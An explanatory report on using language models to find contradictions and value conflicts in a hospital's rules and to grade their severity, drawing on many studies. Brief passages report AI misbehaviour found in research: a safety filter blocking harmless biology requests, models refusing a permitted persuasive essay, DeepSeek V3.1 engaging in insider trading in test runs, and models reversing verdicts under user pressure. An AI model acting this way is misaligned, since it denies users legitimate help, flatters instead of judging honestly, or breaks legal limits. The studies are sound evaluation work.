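Neither inventing an opposite nor adding context to the passages made a difference in the police library, although both had helped As Sami and colleagues. One possible reason is that the police system searched passages of up to about 600 tokens (word fragments), in which the contradicting rule often appeared among unrelated ones. Another is that As Sami and colleagues made their planted clauses by inverting existing rules, so an invented opposite would resemble them. Real contradictions between two departments' policies may not be exact opposites.

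People are also better at judging whether two passages contradict each other than at finding passages that do. In *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025), human reviewers noticed only 43% of the contradictions planted in invented legal documents. Annotators who judged individual pairs agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 for pairs within one document and 0.83 for pairs across two. A model that misses a quarter of the contradictions in a large collection may therefore still find more contradictions than the hospital's own staff would, though nobody has compared the two on the same policies.

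The more exhaustive design is affordable for targeted checks. Comparing one police procedure with two others, 885 sections in all, took two and a half minutes and cost $1.60. The researchers estimate that comparing that procedure with the department's whole library would take about an hour and cost $40 to $80. A hospital that has just rewritten its complaints procedure could compare it with the legal department's policy for a dollar or two.

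### Rare contradictions and false alarms

Precision falls when contradictions are rare, even if the model is just as good. On the police test pairs, of which about 9% were conflicts, the system raised 57 conflicts, and 23 were real:

precision = 23 ÷ (23 + 34) = 0.40

If real conflicts were ten times rarer, it would find about 2.3 of them and still raise the 34 false alarms:

precision = 2.3 ÷ (2.3 + 34) = 0.06

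The same applies to As Sami's more impressive precision of 0.94. If the local government's policies had contained five contradictions instead of 100, GPT-5.1 would have found about four at the same recall. With the same five false alarms, its precision would have been about 0.43.

Contradictions are presumably rare in published privacy policies, since companies have reason to check them. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave ten such policies to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a short prompt and a detailed one. Of 120 contradictions the models reported, only 18 were real. The researchers counted borderline cases as false alarms, so 18 is a strict count.

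The prompt had a large effect on precision. GPT-5.2 scored 9.1% with the short prompt and 26.3%, the best in the study, with the detailed one, which defined a contradiction. The short prompt produced an objection to WhatsApp's policy because it names an Irish company as the service provider for European users but directs enquiries to an American one. The policy doesn't contradict itself here, because providing the service and handling enquiries are different roles.

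Only three of the 18 real contradictions were found by more than one combination of model and prompt. A hospital that wants high recall should therefore use several combinations, though it will also get the false alarms from each.

### Conflicts that depend on the definition

Some studies also count things that are not contradictions between an institution's own rules. *LLM-Based Detection of Policy-Regulation Conflicts in Philippine Financial Compliance* (Yamzon, Garcia and colleagues) compared 323 internal policies with four regulatory manuals, the longest running to 1.5 million tokens. Two ways of retrieving passages from the manuals gave precisions of 62% and 63%, a difference well within chance. These precisions are respectable, but the abstract gives no recall. Comparing policies with regulations is also closer to the legal check that the hospital's lawyers would do.

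FIND, a benchmark of long financial and other professional documents, has a broader definition that covers any internal inconsistency, including a column of figures that does not add up or a reference to the wrong table. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026), experts planted one inconsistency in each of 375 test documents, and GPT-5 found 64% of them from a single prompt. *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), from Kensho, the company that built the benchmark, reports 76% for the newer GPT-5.5. Length still affected the results, with GPT-5.5 finding 92% in short labour-market reports but 60% in bond disclosures, which are about ten times as long.

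GPT-5 also reported inconsistencies that nobody had planted, and the experts judged 52.5% of a sample to be real. They first graded the findings separately and agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.31, so the exact percentage depends on how they settled their differences. Success with planted errors doesn't guarantee success with natural ones. In a separate set of real financial reports, the best models found only 7% to 11% of the errors that analysts had already identified, most of which were in long tables.

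Language models also did badly on clinical guidelines, which might seem closest to the hospital's own rules. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, studied 12 Chinese guidelines on a class of diabetes drugs. Over 90% of the conflicts arose only for patients who met the conditions of both rules. For example, chronic kidney disease is a reason to give one of these drugs and low blood pressure is a reason not to, so the guidelines conflict only for someone with both. Language models working alone found between 8% and 18% of the conflicts in a test set, and GPT-5's F1 score was 0.298.

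Xie and Du did much better by having a model translate each rule into logic and handing the result to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Their automated system reached an F1 of 0.861. R1 and R2 would look roughly like this:

- R1: if the patient has come to harm and day 10 is ending, staff must have told the patient.
- R2: if the patient has come to harm and the legal review is open, staff must not have told the patient.

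The solver looks for a case in which both conditions hold and immediately finds one, a harmed patient on day 10 with an open review. It cannot remove the conflict by adding an assumption that the rules are about different things. But its result depends on the model's translation of the rules, and the model got only 80% of them exactly right. More than half of the errors involved missing context, such as a condition that appeared only in a section heading, so using a solver does not remove the need for surrounding text. The comparison also somewhat favours the new system, because the test pairs came from that system's own output, which experts then corrected, so the test left out any conflict the system had never detected.

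| Texts and task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Local-government policies, planted contradictions, staged system (As Sami and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Same policies and the university's, whole documents, contradictions within a document only | below 0.14 | above 0.90 |
| Police policies, right pair supplied (Baker and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Police policies, system must find the pair | not reported | 0.62 |
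| Privacy policies, whole documents (Aryal and colleagues) | 0.09 to 0.26 | unknown |
| Bank policies against regulations (Yamzon and colleagues) | 0.62 to 0.63 | not reported |
| Professional documents, GPT-5 (Lovering and colleagues) | 0.53 on unplanted findings | 0.64 on planted ones |
| Clinical guidelines, language models alone (Xie and Du) | not reported | 0.08 to 0.18 |

For the hospital, the police figures are probably a better guide than the local government's, because the police test used naturally occurring conflicts and required the system to search a real library. The figures are still uncertain, because the test contained only 26 conflicts and other models wrote most of the labels, with people checking only the disputed ones. Baker and colleagues warn police departments that a library may still contain conflicts even if the report finds none.

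### Rules that contradict no other rule

Even a system that made no mistakes would miss R3 and R4, because neither contradicts another of the hospital's rules. R3 requires patients to hand in complaints in person on weekdays between 9 and 4. GPT-5 mini could write an opposite rule, such as "Patients may complain at any hour and in any form", but no hospital policy contains anything like it. The system would retrieve harmless clauses about complaints and opening times, and the screening stage would discard them. The system would miss R4 in the same way, since no other rule assigns the investigation to anyone else.

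The hospital could try adding its audit standard to the collection, so that the system also compares each rule with the standard's definitions. Sami and colleagues did something similar with confidentiality agreements, using language models to compare clauses with 12 fixed statements, and the models reached F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.92. Adding the standard might catch R4, because the hospital's definition of fairness includes the sentence "Nobody investigates or decides a complaint in which they have a personal stake." But the report would present R4 as a plain contradiction, without mentioning the time that the rule saves.

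R3's conflict with the definition is harder to find. The definition also requires that anyone be able to complain with about the same effort, whatever their working hours, but R3 does not mention anyone's work. An auditor has to think of a particular patient, such as a bus driver on the day shift, and work out how she would hand in her form.

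## Finding value conflicts by running test cases through the procedure

The bus driver is a test case. With enough cases like hers, the hospital can look for value conflicts that do not show up in any pair of rules. One model writes situations in which two values in the audit standard conflict. Several models then apply the procedure to each situation, as staff would, and another model scores how well each decision serves the two values. If the scores differ widely, the case goes to a person.

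The last step rests on the assumption that everyone who applies a clear rule to the same facts should reach the same decision. A split therefore suggests that the rule leaves something out or has conflicting requirements. The largest test of that assumption used rules written for AI models.

### Stress-testing the rules for AI models

AI companies write rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested the April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the only detailed set then public. These rules combine broad principles, such as assuming that users mean well, with specific prohibitions, so they are more like a hospital's code of conduct than its complaints procedure.

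Earlier researchers had compiled a list of 3,307 values from real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from the list and had models write a user's question for each pair that forces a trade-off between the two values. In one question, the user asks whether an internet company that serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge the poorer customers less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Because a neutral question seldom pushes a model to take sides, the models also wrote two versions of each question in which the user leans heavily towards one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, about 300,000 of which were distinct enough to count separately.

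Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the questions. Asking a model to score the answers directly tends to give inconsistent numbers, so Claude 4 Opus first described seven ways of answering each question, from extreme opposition to a value (0) to extreme support for it (6). Each answer was then scored with the number of the description it matched best.

The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. Each scenario has two values, so it has two standard deviations, and the researchers used the larger. If it is 1.5 or more, at least two models are three or more points apart, the distance from neutral to extreme. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and the models diverged substantially as a group in more than 70,000.

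The next step was to test whether these splits were related to the rules. Five of the twelve models were OpenAI's. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) read OpenAI's full rules and classified each of those five models' answers as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The majority verdict was final, and an ambiguous answer counted as a failure.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | Some pass, some fail | All five fail |
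|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

All five models failed 4.6 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly as in random scenarios. All five failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, more than 13 times the 0.7% rate in those with the least. These two comparisons give the reported range of "5 to 13 times".

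They concentrate on cases where all five models fail, because if five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that obeys them. The middle column shows that in 77% of the high-disagreement scenarios, at least one model found an acceptable answer that the others missed, so the rules did allow one. Someone would have to read about 20 high-disagreement scenarios to find one in which every answer failed.

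Difficulty could also explain part of the increase. The share of scenarios in which at least one model failed rose from 23.9% to 82.1%. If each model errs more often, all five will sometimes err together even when the rules are good. The researchers' case for defects in the rules therefore depends on what they found when they read the scenarios.

### The contradictions and gaps

In some scenarios, a user asks for information that could be dangerous but could also serve legitimate research. Helping may break the safety rules, but refusing breaks the principle of assuming the best intentions. Like R1 and R2, these two principles conflict only in some situations, but here only a particular request reveals the conflict. Most users ask for nothing dangerous, so a model can usually follow both.

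The question about internet prices revealed a less clearly defined problem. One answer emphasised social equity and another emphasised market-based decisions. Both broke the principles of taking an objective point of view and having no agenda, but it is hard to tell what an objective answer would have looked like.

Sometimes the models gave different answers that all passed under the rules. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others offered no alternative, and the rules didn't favour the more helpful answer. A complaints procedure can have the same gap if it allows one clerk to help a patient with the form and another to just point to the box.

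The three judges, one of which (o3) was also among the models being tested, agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected 48.1% of 5,000 answers, and the other two rejected about 36%. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude rejected it on the grounds that the omissions were inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues consider such disagreements useful because they show which terms need a definition, but the disagreements also make the failure rates uncertain. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's rejection was enough.

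### Keeping only real conflicts

A model that writes thousands of cases will write many useless ones. If a patient complains about cold soup and the ward brings her another bowl, openness, fairness and speed don't conflict. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, by Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026), presents ConflictScope, a system that takes any list of values, writes scenarios for each pair, and keeps only those that are realistic and contain a genuine conflict.

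In one of Liu and colleagues' example scenarios, a 74-year-old woman in a nursing home has advanced pancreatic cancer but believes that medication will help. Her daughter asks a chatbot whether to tell her the truth. Honesty favours telling her everything, while harmlessness favours talking about comfort and avoiding the prognosis. The filter is meant to ensure that each option serves one value at the expense of the other, as happens here. The system also has models rate each action on a scale from forbidden through permissible to required. These ratings can reveal differences that a simple choice would not, for instance if two models would both tell the mother but only one rates telling her as required.

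ConflictScope can present a scenario as a multiple-choice question or as an open-ended conversation with a simulated user. In the conversations, models gave less weight to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal ones such as the user's autonomy, than they did in multiple choice. A hospital that wants to know how a model would apply its procedure should therefore have the model write the reply to the patient rather than choose between A and B. Liu and colleagues found that a detailed ranking of values in the model's standing instructions brought its choices 14% closer to that ranking. If the board wants fairness to come before speed, saying so in those instructions will help but won't guarantee that the model complies.

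The hospital's three values form only three pairs, so the hospital has to vary its test cases in other ways. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) describes a system that does this with templates. It places each of 12 conflicts in a public, a professional and a personal setting, then varies the role the model has to support, the time pressure and the framing, producing 1,440 questions. The hospital could give the same complaint to a clerk and to a ward manager, then repeat the test with an hour left before a deadline.

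### One case for R3 and one for R4

Suppose that the hospital gives its whole procedure, including the stated values, to four models.

In the first case, the bus driver works from 8 to 5 on weekdays and emails a complaint about an infection after surgery. Each model writes the clerk's reply. All four tell her to bring the form to the desk, as R3 requires, and model D adds that she can fill it in at home first.

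In the second case, a patient who fell at night complains that the ward had too few nurses. The ward manager had drawn up the rota. Models A and B follow R4 and appoint the ward manager to investigate. Model C has the ward manager gather the records and an outsider decide, and model D appoints the manager of another ward.

A fifth model scores the decisions from 0 to 6, using the definitions in the audit standard. All the scores here are invented.

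| Model | R3 case: fairness | R3 case: speed | R4 case: fairness | R4 case: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 1.25 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 0 | 2.12 | 1.66 |

To calculate the standard deviation, subtract the average from each score, square the results, average the squares and take the square root. For fairness:

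R3: √[(0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.75²) ÷ 4] = √0.1875 = 0.43

R4: √[(2² + 2² + 1² + 3²) ÷ 4] = √4.5 = 2.12

With Zhang's threshold of 1.5, the R4 case goes to a person, who will notice that R4 contains no exception for complaints about the manager's own decisions, and that C and D inferred one from the stated value of fairness. The board can write the exception into the rule or decide it prefers the faster investigation.

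The R3 case falls far below the threshold for disagreement, so a hospital that used only that threshold would discard it. R3 is unfair but clear, so the models all apply it the same way. To catch rules like this, the hospital needs a second trigger, such as an average score below 2 on any value. The R3 case meets this condition because it averages 1.25 for fairness. The R4 case does not, because its high and low scores cancel out, so the hospital still needs the disagreement trigger to catch it.

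### When the rule is not the reason for the disagreement

D may have appointed an outsider because R4 is incomplete, or because D puts fairness first whatever the rules are. *brief explorations in llm value rankings* used Zhang's data to rank each model's values, then predicted choices that weren't used to build the rankings. The predictions were right 62.4% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 88.1% for xAI's Grok 4, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models evidently have lasting priorities, which can make a panel disagree even when the rule is clear.

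Disagreement can also come from parts of the system unrelated to the rules. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet often disagreed on biology, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Opus. The filter blocked harmless requests, such as one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that gaps in the rules are the only cause of the disagreement. They add that the values they tested came from Claude's conversations and that Claude models did most of the scoring, either of which could have biased the results.

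Work on text classification provides better evidence that unclear instructions can make models disagree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students apply the same written instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models tended to disagree about the texts that people also found hard to classify. In the half of the studies where the students agreed most, the chance that two randomly drawn model verdicts on a text differed was 0.075 when the students were unanimous about it and 0.250 when they were split.

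The researchers then rewrote the instructions for one study, adding clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a kappa-like scale, and most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the students. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complex.

The hospital can test R4 the same way by adding the sentence "If the complaint concerns the manager's own decisions, another manager investigates" and running the case again. If all four models now appoint another manager, the missing exception probably caused the disagreement. If they still split, the cause is more likely to be the models. However, agreement does not make the new rule a good one. The models would also agree if the sentence were "The ward manager investigates in every case, including complaints about the manager",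 and the procedure would be less fair than before.

Another way to test the cause is to leave the rule alone and tell the models how to read it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from those that Anthropic wrote for Claude and had five models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the five most disputed rules, they then gave all the models the same method of interpretation, borrowed from how courts read statutes, such as sticking closely to the wording or following the rule's purpose. This generally reduced disagreement, although some methods did little for some rules. If A and B appoint another manager when told to follow the procedure's purpose, the hospital learns that R4 has two plausible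 readings and can choose one.

Rewording the case is a less certain test. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) argues that real ambiguity should leave models unsure, and that confident contradictions, or reversals after a harmless rewording, therefore point to unreliable models. But Nakamura and colleagues found that most models were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on texts that divided people.

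The results also depend on what the hospital compares. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026), a filter based only on how far the models' reasoning diverged caught most of the cases that people disagreed about, but also many that they didn't. A filter that took account of whether the models reached the same conclusion worked better. If two models both appoint another manager, one because of the rota and the other because the patient is frightened, no one needs to decide between them.

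### When the models agree and are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also found scenarios in which OpenAI's models agreed and all failed. In one, a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and all five models refused. The judges counted this as a breach because, under OpenAI's rules, no topic is off limits and models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The rules include a similar example, in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. One could defend the refusals by citing the rules on factual accuracy, so there is probably a real tension between the rules, which a search for disagreement between models would have missed.

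Such shared errors are common. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and on 9.1% of these they contradicted the human majority. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

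independent votes = models ÷ (1 + (models − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine models are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. If the same correlation held for the hospital's complaints, its four models would be worth 4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.391) = 1.84 votes. The real figure could be higher or lower, because judging sentences is a different task from judging fairness.

Using models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared pairs of models on claims known to be false, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity as well as their written answers. With one method of reading that activity, two models from the same family both accepted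 a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. More accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors are more strongly correlated.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They give each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If a model labels both as true, one of those answers must be wrong. The hospital could ask in one prompt whether the reply to the bus driver meets the definition of fairness, and in another whether the reply violates that definition. This would catch a model that answers yes to everything, but not one whose answers are wrong but consistent with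 each other.

To find consistent errors, people have to read a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with a random sample anyway, and only then reading the texts on which the models disagree. The cases can also miss problems. If no model writes about a patient who fears the ward manager, none of the scores will reflect that fear. Past complaints are a good supplement because they come from people who had the problem.

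### From rules for AI to rules for people

The closest test on rules written for people is *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, by Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026). They wrote 20 versions of a university policy on free speech, from platitudes about a welcoming environment to wording based on the legal test for incitement, and applied them to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty people, split equally among the American left, right and centre, judged each policy. A language model then did the same while playing characters such as an administrator and a student activist.

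Each judge answered two questions about a case: does the policy permit this, and does the policy prohibit it? A "no" to both means that the policy leaves the case open. This would work well for R4, which neither permits nor prohibits an outside investigator in so many words. The score for a case depends on the average share of verdicts in favour:

disagreement = 4 × share in favour × (1 − share in favour)

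The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. The scores of the simulated and real judges had a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean that they put the 20 policies in the same order. Asking a model how ambiguous a policy was, or how much people would disagree about it, did worse. So working through concrete cases helps, but the correlation is only moderate and comes from one subject and 20 policies. The hospital could use such scores to decide which rules to discuss with staff first, but a low score would not show that all staff understand a rule in the same way.

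OpenAI's models had also learned their rules in training, and those rules were meant to govern the models' own answers. The hospital's rules govern clerks and managers, and the models have no access to how these people apply them in practice.

Dong et al. and He et al. both point out that drafters sometimes leave a rule unclear on purpose, so that it can fit circumstances they did not foresee. He et al. add that this is workable in legal systems because higher courts review how judges interpret the law, and that the training of AI models has no comparable safeguard. A hospital may or may not have one. A panel of models would disagree about a rule that staff must answer complaints "promptly", but the rule could work well if patients can appeal when the answer is slow.

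Dong and colleagues also warn that simulated judges could make it look as if an institution has consulted people when it has not. Even if the hospital has a model play the patient who fell, it still has to ask real patients whether they would trust a ward manager to investigate the manager's own rota.

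## How consistent models are when they judge how serious a conflict is

An audit of a whole hospital can produce dozens of findings. The board will want to see the worst first, so it could have the model grade each conflict as minor, moderate or serious. The grade may determine whether the board discusses rule R4 next week or next year, so it should depend on the rule and not on the prompt's wording.

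The hospital can check this in four ways:

- It can send the same prompt several times.
- It can describe R4 in different words.
- It can describe R4 from another person's viewpoint, or ask for the grade in another format.
- It can compare the grade with principles that the model states elsewhere, such as that nobody should judge their own case.

A model may pass one consistency check and fail another. Most of the evidence comes from personal dilemmas in which models had to decide who was to blame or what someone should do. None of the studies below had models judge how serious a conflict in an institution's rules was.

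### Sending the same prompt again

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, and could also answer that they were unable to decide. The developers of all four models have since released newer ones.

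Each model first judged every original post three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times for 96.1% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3 for 86.6%. A rewording therefore matters only if it changes more verdicts than repeating the prompt does.

Newer models can be about as consistent. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, three times each. For every model and setting, the yes-or-no verdict varied between runs on at most seven scenarios.

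Close calls are harder. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, wrote three workplace scenarios in which two courses of action are defensible. In one, an AI agent at an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for a legal review before it intervenes, much as R2 makes staff wait before they speak to a patient. In another, a customer asks a financial company's agent about its data policy, and the agent can either answer or send a link. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, faced each version 100 times. The researchers then measured how decisive they were:

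decisiveness = 1 − 4 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of runs in which the model took the action. If a model graded R4 as serious in 95 of 100 runs, its decisiveness would be 1 − 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.81. At 60 of 100 runs it would be 0.04, close to the 0 that an even split would give. In the financial scenario, six of the nine models scored below 0.20.

Setting the model's randomness to zero hides how close such decisions are. In a separate test by Libert and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 engaged in insider trading in 5.3% of runs at zero randomness and 53.3% at a moderate setting.

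### Changing the words

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model make small edits to the posts, such as deleting a sentence or adding that the weather was warm. These edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts. Repeating the same prompt changed between 4% and 13%, depending on the model, so the edits themselves probably had little effect.

Rewording also rarely changed the verdicts of Madur's five models. He wrote ten scenarios in two versions each, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish a model that is 95% stable from one that is 80% stable. A larger check in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) covered 262 prompts, including one about whether to rescue a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. Rewording them did not reliably change how often four models put the living creature first, although individual answers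 may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

Libert and colleagues got a very different result. They wrote each scenario in five ways, keeping the numbers and morally relevant facts the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always took the action with one wording and almost never with another, a difference of 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the rate of taking the action varied by more than 50 points between wordings on at least one scenario.

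Claude Sonnet 4.6 also took part in Madur's study and gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs (nine when it reasoned at length first), so the difference probably comes from the cases rather than the model. All five of Madur's models agreed on 79 of his 100 scenarios, so most were not close calls, while Libert and colleagues chose dilemmas with two defensible answers and reported the largest gap they found. R3 is more like Madur's easy cases because it serves none of the hospital's values, while R4 is more like the leak.

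Models were more consistent when the stakes changed. Libert and colleagues made each scenario worse in five steps. For example, the leak eventually reached a nature reserve and a school. A model may change its answer as the scenario gets worse, but it shouldn't change back. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the answers moved steadily in one direction or stayed about the same. In one exception, GPT-5.4 became less willing to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer as the price rose, then more willing again at the highest price.

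The hospital can borrow this test for R3 by shortening the complaints desk's opening hours from 9–4 to 9–12, then to Tuesday mornings only, and checking that the grade never falls. It should average several runs at each step, as Libert and colleagues did, because the grades from a single run could easily be out of order.

### "Should" and "should not"

A rewording can also reverse the question. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. For each dilemma, the models had to agree or disagree with a proposal worded as "They should do it" and, separately, as "They should not do it".

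Four small models agreed with the first form only 24% of the time and disagreed with the second 77% of the time, so they tended to reject whichever form they were given. Rejecting both is consistent if one thinks the action is allowed but not required, but when people read 198 of the answers, they found only one that took this position. The commercial models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, were mostly steadier, though several still shifted substantially.

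Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, had already found a similar lean towards "no" in most of the models they tested, which people did not share. The models also favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the first experiment tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Both biases appeared in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the version without chatbot training, so this training is a likely source.

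Omission bias is the greater worry for an audit because most findings call for a change to an existing rule. If the hospital asks "Should we replace R4?", both biases favour "no", which would keep R4. If it asks "Should we keep R4?", omission bias favours "yes" and the other bias favours "no". A fairer question would describe R4 and an alternative without saying which is in force, and ask which the hospital should adopt.

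### Changing the viewpoint

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also rewrote each post twice to change its viewpoint, once as a first-person account that ended "Am I at fault?" and left out the forum's slang, and once as a third-person story about "the main person". Together, these versions changed 24.3% of the verdicts, ranging from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdicts held under the small edits but not under the change of viewpoint. Across all 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts, 58% of the changed verdicts reversed whether the narrator was to blame.

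Some of this may be reasonable, because a new viewpoint can subtly change how deliberate an act seems or how close two people seem, as the researchers acknowledge. But the models also reacted to how narrators presented themselves. In one post, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the post ended with a question, three of the four models blamed nobody. When it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead, three models switched to blaming him.

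Giving the model a role has a more predictable effect. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, argued for people on either side of a conflict. The researchers scored ten values for each model. In 93 of the 100 cases, a value scored highest when the role favoured it and lowest when the role opposed it. A prompt that begins "You are the ward manager" is therefore useful for collecting arguments for R4 but unsuitable for grading it.

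Models also change their verdicts when the user disagrees. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured this on 240 first-person stories. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini's verdicts moved by 38.1 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 5's by 25.5 and those of the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 2.9. Sonnet 5 was steadier than Sonnet 4.6 when the user disputed the answer without giving an opinion, moving by 4.0 points compared with 15.2.

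Changing a verdict is fine if the model does so only in response to good objections. On factual questions, models distinguish somewhat between helpful and harmful corrections, but *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that they make no such distinction on moral questions. If the ward manager tells the model that R4 is harmless and the model lowers its grade, the lower grade gives the hospital no information about R4.

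### Changing the format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested the effect of question format on 1,200 original and rewritten posts. They compared three formats: a verdict followed by an explanation, an explanation followed by a verdict, and a verdict followed by an explanation with the instructions moved to the system prompt. Agreement between the formats was only 67.6% (kappa = 0.55).

When the models got only the post, with no request for a verdict, they mostly offered support and practical advice, and the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Someone who asks a chatbot what it thinks of R4 may therefore get a much milder answer than someone who asks for a grade.

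The researchers conclude that format matters more than anything else they varied, but their figures probably overstate its effect. They chose the 1,200 posts to include equal numbers of four types of verdict. In the full set, over half the verdicts blamed the other party, and that verdict was by far the most stable, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. Another model also had to translate the free-form advice into verdicts, and two people doing that task reached a kappa of only 0.57.

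Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". *ABHBench* (2026) reports that the order of the options had no significant effect for most of the models it tested, but had an effect in 9.6% of cases for OpenAI's o3 and 8.9% for o3-mini. Because these effects differ between models, the hospital has to test the model it uses.

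Models that reason at length before answering are still inconsistent. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated the format test with four such models, 19.4% of the verdicts changed.

### Keeping to stated principles

Models may endorse a principle in general but give it less weight in a particular case. In the study of value conflicts with GPT-5.6 Sol, the ten models responded first to general statements, for example that everyone should have equal opportunities, and then to concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the relative priority of universalism (everyone's welfare) fell in eight models, while that of benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) rose in all ten. A model might therefore endorse equal access to the complaints desk and still grade R3 as minor.

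*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested whether models are consistent within a single ethical theory. The prompts suggested deontology (following moral rules), utilitarianism (producing the best outcome) or virtue ethics (acting as a good person would), with three versions of each theory for each of four scenarios. The researchers translated the answers into logical statements and checked for contradictions between each pair of versions. The share of contradictory pairs, averaged over three models, ranged from zero to 78% depending on the theory and scenario.

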